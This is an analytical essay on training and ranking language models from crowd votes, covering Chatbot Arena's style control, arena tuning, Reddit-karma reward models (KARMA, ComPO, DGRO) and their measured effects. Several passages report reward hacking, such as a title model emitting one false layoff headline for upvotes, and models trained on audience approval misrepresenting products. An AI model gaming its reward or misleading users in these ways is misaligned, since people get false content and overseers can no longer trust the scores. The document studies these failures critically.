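Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn visitors' votes into model ratings. Each visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one without seeing how anyone else voted. Hiding other people's votes prevents herding, but an answer's appearance can still influence voters.

In August 2024, the site's operators asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed when they controlled for length and Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. The operator, now called Arena, says length had by far the largest effect and Markdown had much less.

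The correction adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula. For length alone, it looks like this:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + γd)))

Here a and b are the models' ratings, d measures how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the effect of length, estimated from all the votes together. If the two models answer equally well but A writes more, and γd is 0.3, A will win 57% of the votes. An uncorrected fit would rate A higher, whereas the corrected fit attributes A's extra wins to length and rates the two equally.

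Longer answers sometimes deserve to win, though, because they contain more useful detail. If half of that 0.3 came from such detail, A should win 54% of the time, and the correction would remove credit that A had earned. The votes don't record why people preferred the longer answer, so the fit cannot separate the effect of useful detail from that of padding.

Style can also outweigh accuracy. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Loading time may also affect votes. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a rival leaderboard, controls for it as well as for length and formatting.

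### Tuning a model for the arena

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on the arena. Users were puzzled because they found it worse than models ranked below it. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on the arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one available to users. Surge AI reports that when someone asked this model for the time, it produced bulleted options, bold text and emojis without answering. Surge also reviewed 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. However, Surge sells human evaluation of AI models, so it has a commercial reason to think poorly of free votes.

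Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on the arena leading up to the Llama 4 release. Companies could test many variants and publish only the best. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the arena.

They also tested whether training on arena data helps a model do well on the arena. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times on about 166,000 examples, varying only the share that came from arena battles. Then they tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from arena visitors, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. For ArenaHard, GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

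| Training data from the arena | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on arena-like prompts more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the arena. The fall on MMLU is too small and uneven to show real harm, especially with only one run per mixture. MMLU is also a poor test of whether the model became more helpful in conversation, so the arena data may have improved the model in ways that MMLU doesn't measure.

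Some of the gain could come from familiarity with the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. The experiment used samples from battles as training data but did not use the votes as a reward, so its results reflect familiarity with the arena's questions more than the effect of pleasing its voters.

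### The operators' reply

Arena makes the fair objection that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much on the arena. Singh and colleagues answer this in part by citing a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard's rankings and the arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on arena data.

Arena also argues that private testing inflates scores very little. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds about 11 rating points, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 51.6%. A rough calculation supports this estimate. With 3,000 votes, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-rated of 50 identical variants will score about 2.25 standard errors too high, or 14 points. This inflation shrinks as the chosen variant receives new votes.

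But companies test variants that differ from one another. If they differ in style, private testing finds the style that arena voters like best, and new votes from the same kind of voter will confirm the choice. Maverick's case suggests that a sizeable gain can come from a model that is better at winning votes, though Arena maintains that it must come from a substantially better model.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that Arena ignored this incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the winner in its first response. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and to limit private variants, perhaps to three per company at a time. For companies that test more than ten variants in parallel, Arena instead promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. It also promised to identify retired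 models more clearly.

Retiring a model can affect the rankings because users' questions change over time. English prompts fell from over 80% of the total in April 2023 to nearly half by January 2025, but a retired model keeps a rating based on the older questions. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on a changing mix of tasks and found that retiring one halfway through changed the ranking of the others.

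In 2026 Arena still lets companies test multiple variants before release and defends its ratings with the arguments described above. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, describes the same basic system of blind, side-by-side votes.

### How forum members would redesign voting

Forum members have noticed many of these problems. *Improving on the Karma System* (2021), a post on LessWrong, lists ten faults in the forum's score, called karma. A high score may mean that a post is informative, funny or agreeable to people who already shared its view. A post with 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes gets the same score as one with 10 upvotes and none. Members who skim can vote on far more posts than members who read carefully, so quick reactions count for more.

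The post proposes that readers press a button to thank the writer and separately rate the writing on a five-star scale. Moderators would carefully assess a sample of posts, and members whose ratings matched the moderators' would gain influence. Each post would start with two artificial ratings, of 1.75 and 3.75 stars. If the first reader gave five stars, and that rating had the same weight as each artificial one, the average would be 3.5 instead of 5.

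This limits how far the first rating can move the average, but later readers would still see the result. The post predicts that bandwagon voting would remain about as bad as before. Giving moderators the final word would also change what a developer learns from the data, because the ratings would increasingly predict the judgment of the moderators, who might be better informed, rather than that of the community.

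LessWrong has since added a separate vote for agreement on comments. A reader can now mark a comment as valuable but wrong, and a developer could train on the votes for value without rewarding agreement. This works only if people keep the two judgments apart. *Style Over Substance* similarly had judges score answers on several dimensions instead of one. Separate scores made AI judges noticeably better at assessing factual accuracy but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgments.

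The LessWrong post also proposes eigenkarma, which gives more weight to votes from members whom other trusted members have upvoted. This could reduce the influence of careless voters, but it would still reward popularity among the smaller group of trusted members. New members would also start with little or no influence.

A simpler remedy is to hide scores while people are voting. In a MetaFilter discussion of Muchnik's experiment (2013), one member noted that Reddit can hide comment scores for a set time after posting. Hiding scores does not help much if the site still puts the highest-scoring comment at the top. Shuffling the comments would fix that. Glenski and Weninger cite research in which random ordering gave the least biased ratings but showed people a lot of uninteresting material.

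### What statistics can and cannot correct

A developer can correct for an influence on votes if someone recorded it and it varied for reasons unrelated to quality. Position on the page meets both conditions if a site sometimes shuffles its comments and records where each one appeared. Suppose 800 visitors read the top comment and 80 upvote it, while 100 read the tenth comment and 20 upvote it. The top comment has four times as many upvotes, but only 10% of its readers upvoted it, compared with 20% for the tenth. This correction requires the site's records of how many people read each comment, so a developer who has only the final scores cannot make it.

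Length and formatting are easy to record, but like tone, they don't vary independently of quality. Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the arena's style correction to emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, but Arena acknowledges that positive answers may tend to be better. Researchers would need to show voters the same answer in different styles to separate the effects of style and quality. Incomplete corrections can still cause problems in training, since *From Lists to Emojis* found that a significant bias emerged even when biased examples made up less than 1% of the data.

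Herding is harder to correct for. An experiment can estimate the average effect of an early upvote, but it cannot identify which comments in an old dataset got their scores through luck. In the urn model, the same two comments are as likely to finish 76–26 as 26–76, and nobody could tell from the final scores that they were equal. Knowing the order of the votes would help a little, because the earliest voters had less to follow. Collecting some votes before anyone can see the score is better.

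Statistical corrections also cannot supply judgments that nobody made. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that refer to Chaucer. A developer who wants a broader mix can give more weight to rare topics, but not to missing ones. Similarly, if no voter noticed an error, correcting for style or position cannot reveal that everyone preferred a wrong answer.

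## A reward model trained on Reddit karma from 14,000 communities

The Stanford researchers chose 18 subreddits where people value helpful answers. In May 2026, Scott and Roberts, of Tennessee Tech University, tried learning from a far wider range. *KARMA*, named after Reddit's word for a score, uses about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities, an average of fewer than 30 comments per community. Scott and Roberts wanted models to "read the room" by sensing when a joke, sympathy or formality is called for, and hoped that what models learned from votes in so many communities would carry over to ordinary chat.

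### The 40% rule

Raw scores from a huge forum and a tiny one are not comparable. Scott and Roberts therefore label a comment as rewarding if it scores at least 40% as many points as the comment it replies to. A reply to a 50-point comment needs 20 points, so one with 15 counts as unrewarding, while a 2-point reply to a 5-point comment counts as rewarding.

Dividing by the parent's score corrects for the size of the forum and the popularity of the thread, but not for how many people see the reply. Suppose 1,000 people read the parent and 10% upvote it. A reply with the same upvote rate needs at least 400 readers to reach 40% of the parent's score. If it arrives late and only 300 people read it, it falls short, even though its readers liked it just as much. Lucky early votes for the parent also raise the score every reply beneath it needs.

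The rule works worst at low scores. A Reddit comment starts with 1 point, so under a parent with 1 or 2 points, a reply passes without any votes. Scott and Roberts mention no minimum score. *Conversation Modeling on Reddit using a Graph-Structured LSTM* (2017), an earlier attempt to predict karma, describes its distribution as highly skewed toward low-karma comments. Some replies may therefore be labeled "rewarding" only because nobody downvoted them.

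Scott and Roberts print one training example, in which a Reddit user asks why people are so uncurious when they carry the library of Alexandria in their pockets. The comment labelled as rewarding was "AI didn't kill curiosity, it just made distraction way easier than learning." It is neatly phrased, but it offers no evidence and makes almost the same point as another reply beside it. Voters may have found it witty, agreed with it or thought it true, and the label would be the same in each case.

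### How well the model predicts karma

The reward model is a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open model. It scores one comment at a time instead of comparing two, and outputs the probability that the comment is rewarding. Its input includes the post, the parent comment and some neighbouring replies, but not the author, the subreddit or the time of posting.

After training on about 360,000 comments, the model labelled 70.8% of held-out comments correctly. Its AUC was 0.750, which means it gives a random rewarding comment a higher probability than a random unrewarding one 75% of the time.

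Scott and Roberts don't report what share of the held-out comments were rewarding, so it is unclear how accurate a model would be if it always guessed the more common label. Their F1 score narrows the range. F1 combines the share of "rewarding" predictions that are right with the share of rewarding comments that the model finds. Assuming the usual definition, an F1 of 0.717 and an accuracy of 70.8% are possible together only if between 37% and 66% of the comments were rewarding. Always guessing the more common label would then be right 50% to 66% of the time. The model beats this baseline throughout that range, but its advantage could be as small as about 5 percentage points.

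### Training on chat and on Reddit threads

Scott and Roberts used this reward to train six language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained each model in two separate runs, one on UltraChat-200k, a curated set of chatbot conversations, and one on Reddit threads, using the same reward model for both. They expected the chat data to cause fewer side effects because it would not expose the language models to Reddit's text.

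The table shows how many of the six models improved on each test. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Test | Improved after chat data | Improved after Reddit threads |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising humour | 6 | 6 |
| Classifying sentiment | 5 | 1 |
| Less toxic text | 5 | 3 |
| Less sycophancy | 5 | 2 |
| Lower stereotype score | 6 | 5 |
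| MMLU | 0 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 3 |

The humour result is weaker than it looks in the table. Scores started between 0.489 and 0.512 and finished between 0.500 and 0.535. On a test with equal numbers of jokes and other texts, guessing would score 0.5, so even the best model could barely recognise a joke. Recognising jokes is also a narrow test of whether a model can judge the right tone for a situation, and Scott and Roberts did not ask people to rate the tone of the trained models' replies.

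Chat data improved sentiment classification most in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, from 0.376 to 0.429. It also nearly halved toxicity in the larger Falcon model, from 0.068 to 0.038. Training on Reddit threads made Llama and both Falcon models more toxic, as Scott and Roberts had feared, but it made all three Pythia models less toxic.

Sycophancy, here the tendency to agree with a user's stated beliefs, did not change as Scott and Roberts expected. In the smaller Falcon model, it fell from 0.482 to 0.383 with chat data and to 0.182 with Reddit threads. The Pythia models scored about zero from the start, so their scores had little room to fall. Llama's score rose from 0.998 to 1.011 with chat data and to 1.103 with Reddit threads. Scott and Roberts suspect that Llama could more easily exploit a reward model from its own family.

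The stereotype test, CrowS-Pairs, compares the probabilities a model assigns to two nearly identical sentences, one of which fits a stereotype. A pair might differ only in whether women or men are called bad drivers. Scott and Roberts treat lower scores as better, but five of the six models started below zero. If zero means that a model assigns both sentences equal probability, those five already favored the sentences that don't fit the stereotype, and chat data moved them further from neutral. The smallest Pythia model went from −0.19 to −2.07. Llama moved from 0.023 to −0.026, which is no closer to zero. A model that assigns a much higher probability to men being bad drivers is not obviously fairer than one that assigns both sentences equal probability.

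### Truthfulness

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. GPT-3's answer was that you may develop arthritis, but nothing in particular happens. Voters who believe the myth might well upvote that answer, so a karma reward could plausibly make models do worse on this test.

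| Model | TruthfulQA before | After chat data | After Reddit threads | MMLU before (%) | After chat data (%) | After Reddit threads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 36.9 |
| Falcon-7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 | 65.3 | 64.3 | 62.3 |
| Llama-8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 | 54.1 | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| Pythia-70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 | 19.8 | 19.2 | 19.5 |
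| Pythia-1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 | 23.3 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 | 24.8 | 24.1 | 24.3 |

Higher scores are better on both MMLU and TruthfulQA. MMLU scores fall in all 12 trained models, usually by less than a point. TruthfulQA scores fall in nine and rise in three, the Pythia models trained on Reddit threads. The abstract of *KARMA*, however, states that factuality falls consistently in all conditions.

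Scott and Roberts argue that the conflict with accuracy lies in the reward itself, because TruthfulQA scores fell in all six models trained on chat data, which contained no Reddit text. They also argue that the models had not simply forgotten what they knew, since MMLU scores barely changed. This second argument is reasonable for Falcon and Llama. However, the Pythia models' MMLU scores could not have revealed forgetting, because they were all below 25% before training, and guessing scores 25% on MMLU's four-option questions.

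A more serious problem is that Scott and Roberts never explain the negative TruthfulQA scores. Lin and colleagues report the percentage of answers that are true, which can't be negative. Nor can the score in their multiple-choice version, which is the true answers' share of the probability assigned to all the listed answers.

A score of −23 could be the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a true answer. That number can fall while the model becomes more truthful. Suppose a model gives a log-probability of −23 to the correct answer about cracking knuckles and −22 to the myth that it causes arthritis. Training then makes longer answers more likely, so both of these short answers become less likely. The correct one falls to −35 and the myth to −36. The correct answer's share of their combined probability has risen from 27% to 73%, but the model's score has dropped by 12, about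 as much as Falcon's and Llama's did.

The figure could also be an automatic score, calculated as the similarity of an answer's wording to a true reference answer minus its similarity to a false one. A fall would then be evidence of more falsehoods. But irrelevant or garbled text matches neither reference and scores near zero, which would look like a large improvement on −23.

This might explain the Pythia results. After training on Reddit threads, the two smaller Pythia models have almost identical TruthfulQA scores, −5.435 and −5.436, though one model is 14 times the size of the other. Their stereotype scores are identical, as are their sycophancy scores. Greater truthfulness seems unlikely to have produced such close matches. Training may have reduced both models to similar, uninformative output, or the tables may contain a copying error.

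### Is karma to blame?

Even if the declines are real, the experiment can't attribute them to karma without a comparison run that uses the same training with a different reward. Scott and Roberts could shuffle the labels, train another reward model on them, and repeat the PPO runs. If TruthfulQA scores fell just as far, the cause would be the training procedure rather than what Reddit users like. It would take less compute to have the existing reward model score true and false answers to the TruthfulQA questions. If it scored the false answers higher, their explanation would be much more convincing.

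The reward model is also a poor stand-in for the voters when it judges chat. It was trained on forum threads, not answers to ordinary requests, so it may score those answers badly. It is much smaller than three of the models it trains, so it probably misses factual errors that a knowledgeable Reddit user would catch. Even if voters care a good deal about accuracy, a model this small might not learn that from their votes. Scott and Roberts's conclusion that being rewarded across social media communities typically means giving up strict factuality therefore goes well beyond their evidence.

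Their suspicion has some support elsewhere. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches that a simulated audience would like. With one training method, Qwen3-8B misrepresented products 57% more often, though from a low base. Llama-3.1-8B's increase was only 6%, well within the variation between runs of the untrained model. When the audience had demographic profiles instead of biographies, Qwen's increase fell to 8.5%. Audience approval can evidently encourage misrepresentation, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the audience.

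A decline would be unusual for this kind of training. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, a post by TruthfulQA's makers, reports that chat models do substantially better on the benchmark than untuned models of similar general ability. It also stresses that TruthfulQA covers only a narrow aspect of truthfulness.

No independent group appears to have repeated *KARMA*. *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) reports better humour and comparable reasoning from a similar method, but it comes from the same team. Replication matters here because a related finding did not hold up well. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, an ICLR blog post, re-examined one of the settings in which RLHF had seemed to make a model more misleading. About 86% to 88% of the examples omitted the information needed to answer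 correctly, so the model could hardly learn to be right. Switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and making minor fixes removed the reward hacking (earning reward in unintended ways).

The six models in *KARMA* differ greatly from current frontier models. Pythia dates from 2023, and none of the six has more than 8 billion parameters. A frontier model knows far more and has had much more training in truthfulness, so it might lose less truthfulness under a karma reward. It would also be better at finding whatever the reward model overvalues.

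### Better predictions, worse behaviour

Scott and Roberts also trained a reward model that saw each comment's subreddit and time of posting. It predicted karma better, with AUC rising from 0.750 to 0.772 and F1 from 0.717 to 0.752. They then used it to train the smaller Falcon model and the mid-sized Pythia model.

| Model | Test | Before training | Text-only reward | Reward with subreddit and time |
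|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | Humour (higher is better) | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
| Falcon-1B | Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Falcon-1B | Sycophancy (lower is better) | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |
| Pythia-1B | Humour | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Pythia-1B | Toxicity | 0.071 | 0.053 | −0.018 |
| Pythia-1B | Sycophancy | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

Falcon did worse on all three tests than it had before any training, and its toxicity rose by more than 70%. Pythia's humour score hardly changed, and its sycophancy score was slightly lower. Its toxicity score is listed as −0.018, which would be the best in the table but may be a mistake, because a toxicity score shouldn't be negative and −0.018 is the difference between the other two figures in that row. The evidence that extra information made the reward worse therefore comes mainly from one small model, Falcon.

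Scott and Roberts explain the result as shortcut learning, where a model does well on familiar data by relying on a cue that will not help elsewhere. Suppose 80% of replies in a joke forum pass the 40% rule, compared with 20% in a technical forum of the same size. A model that uses only the forum's name can label 80% of the comments correctly. It would be useless as a reward, because every answer to a question is in the same forum and would get the same score, while training a policy requires scores that distinguish better answers from worse ones.

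When the forum's name is enough to predict many of the labels, training puts less pressure on the model to learn from the text. The name would do little harm if it only added a fixed amount to every answer's score, because the differences between answers would stay the same.

Missing inputs may also explain the finding. A chat prompt has no subreddit or posting time, and Scott and Roberts do not say what they gave the reward model instead. A blank or invented entry could have made its scores unreliable even if it had learned to read comments well. They could test this by scoring the same chat answers under several subreddit names and checking whether the ranking changes. Telling a reward model the community can still help when the model will serve that community, so the finding doesn't mean developers should always hide it.

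### Testing a reward before using it

RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the model only approximates data that itself captures people's preferences incompletely. Accuracy on held-out votes is especially misleading when the test mixes comments from different threads, because some of that accuracy comes from predicting which threads get more upvotes. Comparing replies only within a thread, as the Stanford pairs do, removes the advantage of identifying the subreddit.

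Developers can also check a reward model for biases directly. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI researchers developed for turning a reward model into a written rubric. Applied to a model trained on karma, it might show whether the model rewards sound answers or just neat lines about curiosity. *One Bias After Another* (2026) offers a way to reduce simple biases in a finished reward model using little labelled data. But it also found that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, so these biases are difficult to eliminate.

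A reward model that ranks existing comments well can still fail when a policy starts writing new ones. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*, Kyle Corbitt, founder of the model-training company OpenPipe, recalls training a model to write titles for Hacker News, a technology news forum. He collected about 100,000 stories and trained a reward model to predict a story's upvotes from its title and text. The predictions were quite good, and the titles slowly improved for about 100 training steps. The title-writing model learned, for instance, that the forum's users prefer titles with only the first letter capitalised.

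Then the average predicted score jumped from around 3 to around 180. The model had started giving every story the same title, "Google lays off 75% of workforce effectively immediately". If true, that title would no doubt have done well on Hacker News. Most of the collected titles presumably matched their stories, so training did little to teach the reward model to penalize a mismatch, and testing it on held-out titles would not have exposed the problem.

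Corbitt fixed it by adding a second AI judge, which gave a title zero unless the story supported everything in it. *KARMA* could add a similar judge, so that the karma model rewards tone only in answers that pass a factual check. But Corbitt's judge checked each title against its story, and a chatbot's answer about knuckles comes with no text to check it against.

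## Fitting a model to the norms of one community

*KARMA* pooled votes from 14,000 communities. Some researchers think a community's feedback should instead shape only that community's model. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, call this a "middle ground". They argue that a single set of values for everyone overrides minority norms, while a separate model for each person costs too much and has too little data. Members of a community agree often enough that their noisy individual reactions add up to a usable signal.

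Communities reward different things. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. Polite and supportive language was the strongest predictor of a highly upvoted comment in advice forums, but it counted slightly against a comment in gaming forums. Writing in the first person helped in advice forums and hurt in science forums.

Pooling the votes reduces accuracy less than these differences suggest. The best pooled model that Goyal and colleagues trained scored a highly upvoted comment above a less popular one 73% of the time, compared with 74% for separate models trained for each forum. Either most of what voters reward is common to many communities, or a pooled model can usually identify the kind of forum from the comment.

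### Naming the community in the prompt

The 2024 study *ComPO* tried a simple way to fit one model to many communities, which was to put the subreddit's name in front of the question. The researchers first trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, to imitate upvoted comments with the name in place. Then they ran DPO with the name included in its score. For a response y to question x in subreddit r, this is

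score(y) = β × ln [ p(y | r, x) / p₀(y | r, x) ]

where p comes from the model in training and p₀ from the starting model. The loss is the usual one, but the same answer can now gain probability under one subreddit's name and lose it under another's.

The training data contains 1.37 million pairs from 187 subreddits. Unlike the Stanford team, these researchers picked forums that cover similar topics but have different norms. r/AskHistorians expects detailed answers with sources, while r/history does not. They selected pairs using Stanford's timing rule and the stricter limits from its cooking experiment. Each pair comes from a single thread, so the model cannot use the subreddit's name as a shortcut, as may have happened in *KARMA*.

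GPT-4 judged the results. Given the subreddit's name, a question and two answers, it predicted which answer would get more upvotes there. In the table, "no name" is a model trained the same way but without subreddit names. "Wrong name" is the *ComPO* model given the name of a random subreddit from the same domain.

| Domain | Training pairs | Win rate against no name (%) | Win rate against wrong name (%) |
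|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 232,306 | 56.7 | 52.2 |
| Science | 160,854 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| History | 28,645 | 62.3 | 56.2 |
| Politics | 242,485 | 59.7 | 58.8 |
| Gender and sexuality | 706,981 | 55.0 | 54.0 |

Naming the right community helps in every domain. In politics, naming the wrong community is about as bad as naming none. In finance, however, the right name improves on no name by much more than it improves on a wrong one, so most of the gain there seems to have little to do with identifying the specific forum. Better writing may explain part of that gain, since human annotators marked 14.2% of *ComPO*'s answers as gibberish or repetitive, compared with 18.8% for the model without names.

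The subreddit's name made much less difference to reward models that ranked existing comments, raising their accuracy by between 0.1 points in science and 1.2 points in gender and sexuality. Members of the same subreddit wrote both comments in each pair, so neither is likely to read as if an outsider wrote it. A model that writes its own answers can sound like an outsider, so the name can help it more. The name also helped less when the question itself made the subreddit easy to guess.

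### Whether the judges know the community

Nobody posted these answers on Reddit, so they have no real votes. To check GPT-4, the researchers recruited people who resembled each subreddit's members, such as conservatives for r/Conservative, and asked which answer the subreddit would upvote. Across eight subreddits, these annotators chose *ComPO*'s answer 46.5% of the time and the other model's 37.1%, and called the rest ties. The gap was widest for r/Conservative, at 50.6% to 27.6%. Only 58% of the annotators used the subreddit they judged at least occasionally, and the others browsed it for five to ten minutes first.

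One r/Conservative user asked whether any news source was right about 90% of the time. The model without subreddit names recommended CNN, the *New York Times* and the BBC, among others. *ComPO* recommended *Reason*, *National Review*, Bloomberg and Fox News, and all the annotators preferred its answer. They were probably right about which answer the subreddit would upvote, but the user had asked about accuracy, which doesn't depend on the subreddit.

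Annotators and GPT-4 could both reach that verdict from a stereotype of conservatives, without knowing much about r/Conservative. Lin and Wei found something similar when they tested 17 language models on thousands of subreddits. Given a description of a community and about four replies, the best model picked the reply that members preferred only 40% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 39% of the time. But when GPT-4o saw how a community's preferences were divided among the replies, it picked the right community from a list 84% of the time. Models also did worse on small communities, whose members are the hardest to recruit as judges.

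Goyal and colleagues found that GPT-4o, without examples or context, missed over 80% of the comments that communities valued most. It tended to reject short jokes, in-jokes and swearing as low effort. In expert forums such as r/AskHistorians, it sometimes accepted comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. Some of these failures reflect luck in the votes, which no judge could predict, and current models may do better than GPT-4o. Still, a win rate of 55% or 60% from such a judge is only modest evidence that a community would like the answers.

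### Learning from replies that a community accepts

*ComPO* needs votes on competing answers, which many communities don't have. Density-guided response optimization (DGRO), which Gerard and Volkova published in March 2026, needs only a collection of replies that the community has accepted. They use "accepted" loosely, for replies that stay up, draw responses or otherwise become part of the conversation. They reason that if members keep accepting similar replies in similar situations, those replies will form dense clusters, and members would probably prefer a new reply that falls inside a cluster.

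The method has five steps:

1. An encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, processes every past post and every accepted reply. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so they can be treated as nearby points in space.
2. For a new post, the program finds the 150 most similar past posts and collects the replies to them.
3. It measures how densely those replies are packed around each candidate reply. Gerard and Volkova call this the acceptance density.
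4. It ranks the candidates by density and makes preference pairs, marking the reply in the denser area as preferred.
5. The policy trains on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

The third step uses a kernel density estimate, a standard statistical method in which every accepted reply contributes to the density around it and the contribution fades with distance:

density = (1/k) × Σ exp(−dⱼ² / 2σ²)

Here k is the number of accepted replies, dⱼ is the distance from the candidate to the j-th reply, and σ controls how quickly a reply's contribution fades with distance. The program sets σ from the median distance between points. It then ranks candidates by the logarithm of the density, which gives the same order as the density itself.

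Suppose a cook asks how to get the seeds out of raspberries, and the program finds four accepted replies to similar questions. Three recommend straining the fruit and one recommends an enzyme. The two candidates are a food mill, which is a kind of strainer, and the enzyme Pectinex. With invented distances and a σ of 0.8, the calculation looks like this:

| Accepted reply | Distance from food mill | Contribution | Distance from Pectinex | Contribution |
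|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine sieve | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.46 |
| Cheesecloth | 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| Jelly bag | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| Enzyme | 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| Density (average) | | 0.70 | | 0.54 |

The food mill reply ranks higher because it is fairly close to three accepted replies, while the Pectinex reply is very close to only one. DPO then trains the model to prefer the food mill reply. The ranking reflects how many earlier cooks said something similar, not which method works better on raspberries.

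### How often the typical reply wins the vote

Gerard and Volkova first tested density on pairs of comments from seven subreddits in the Stanford dataset, which includes votes. The table shows how often the comment with the higher density also had more upvotes. "Global density" compares each comment with 1,000 random replies instead of replies to similar posts. The supervised model is SteamSHP, which learned from the votes.

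| Subreddit | Global density (%) | DGRO's local density (%) | Supervised model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/askhistorians | 60 | 72 | 74 |
| r/askhr | 68 | 71 | 75 |
| r/asksciencefiction | 49 | 65 | 72 |
| r/asksocialscience | 59 | 64 | 80 |
| r/changemyview | 57 | 61 | 68 |
| r/askbaking | 53 | 60 | 65 |
| r/askculinary | 51 | 57 | 72 |

Averaged over the seven subreddits, local density was right 64% of the time and the supervised model 72%. Local density therefore achieved a little under two thirds of the supervised model's improvement over guessing, without using any votes. It came closest to the supervised model on r/askhistorians, but that result comes from 164 test pairs and has a margin of error of about 7 points. On r/askculinary it achieved only about a third of the improvement.

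The method needs little data. On r/askhr, 50 pairs were enough to reach 95% of its best accuracy, though it took 1,450 on r/askhistorians. In a further test on the Stanford data, Gerard and Volkova ran DPO on pairs labelled by density, and the resulting models recovered a substantial share of the accuracy that DPO achieves with real votes.

Density also predicted lopsided votes better than close ones. Across all the subreddits, the rank correlation between accuracy and the strength of agreement was 0.48, and on r/asksciencefiction it was 0.90. (The correlation was statistically significant in five of the seven subreddits according to the text, but in only four according to the table.) Gerard and Volkova argue that a method with a fixed bias towards certain replies would not show this pattern, so density must be capturing community judgment. But a fixed bias towards on-topic replies would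 also produce the pattern if voters reject off-topic replies by wide margins, as they probably do.

A more basic problem is that the pool of "accepted" replies in this test contained the losing comments as well as the winners. No votes therefore leaked into the method, which makes its accuracy more impressive, but density measured what members typically write rather than what they prefer. The losing comments had at least been tolerated, since the Stanford dataset leaves out comments with a score below 2. It would be useful to estimate density from the winners alone. If that predicted votes no better, the signal would come from how typical a reply is, and the community's reactions would add little.

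Typical replies tend to win, but in this test they lost 28% to 43% of the time. These exceptions matter because a reply may be unusual for a good reason, such as correcting a common mistake.

### Eating-disorder and conflict forums

Gerard and Volkova then applied DGRO to communities without preference labels, including eating-disorder support communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and Russian-language communities on the social network VK that document and discuss a conflict. The acceptance signals included upvotes, replies, likes and reposts. All the trained models started from a small Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

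Three AI judges compared DGRO's replies with those of three alternatives: the base model, the base model with examples from the community in its prompt, and a model fine-tuned to imitate the community's text. The judges considered whether each reply suited the post and sounded authentic for that community.

| Community | DGRO's win rate against base model (%) | Against examples in prompt (%) | Against fine-tuning (%) |
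|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4 | 65.8 | 53.8 |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1 | 66.3 | 56.9 |
| Conflict, VK | 80.7 | 59.9 | 55.3 |

DGRO has only a small advantage over fine-tuning on the community's text, which is the most demanding comparison. The size of that advantage is also uncertain for Reddit, because the paper's text reports 58.8% and its table reports 53.8%. The text also reports a p-value below 0.001. Given the table's margin of error of 3.1 points, that is consistent with 58.8%, while 53.8% would give a p-value of about 0.02. The error may therefore be in the table, but only the researchers can confirm this.

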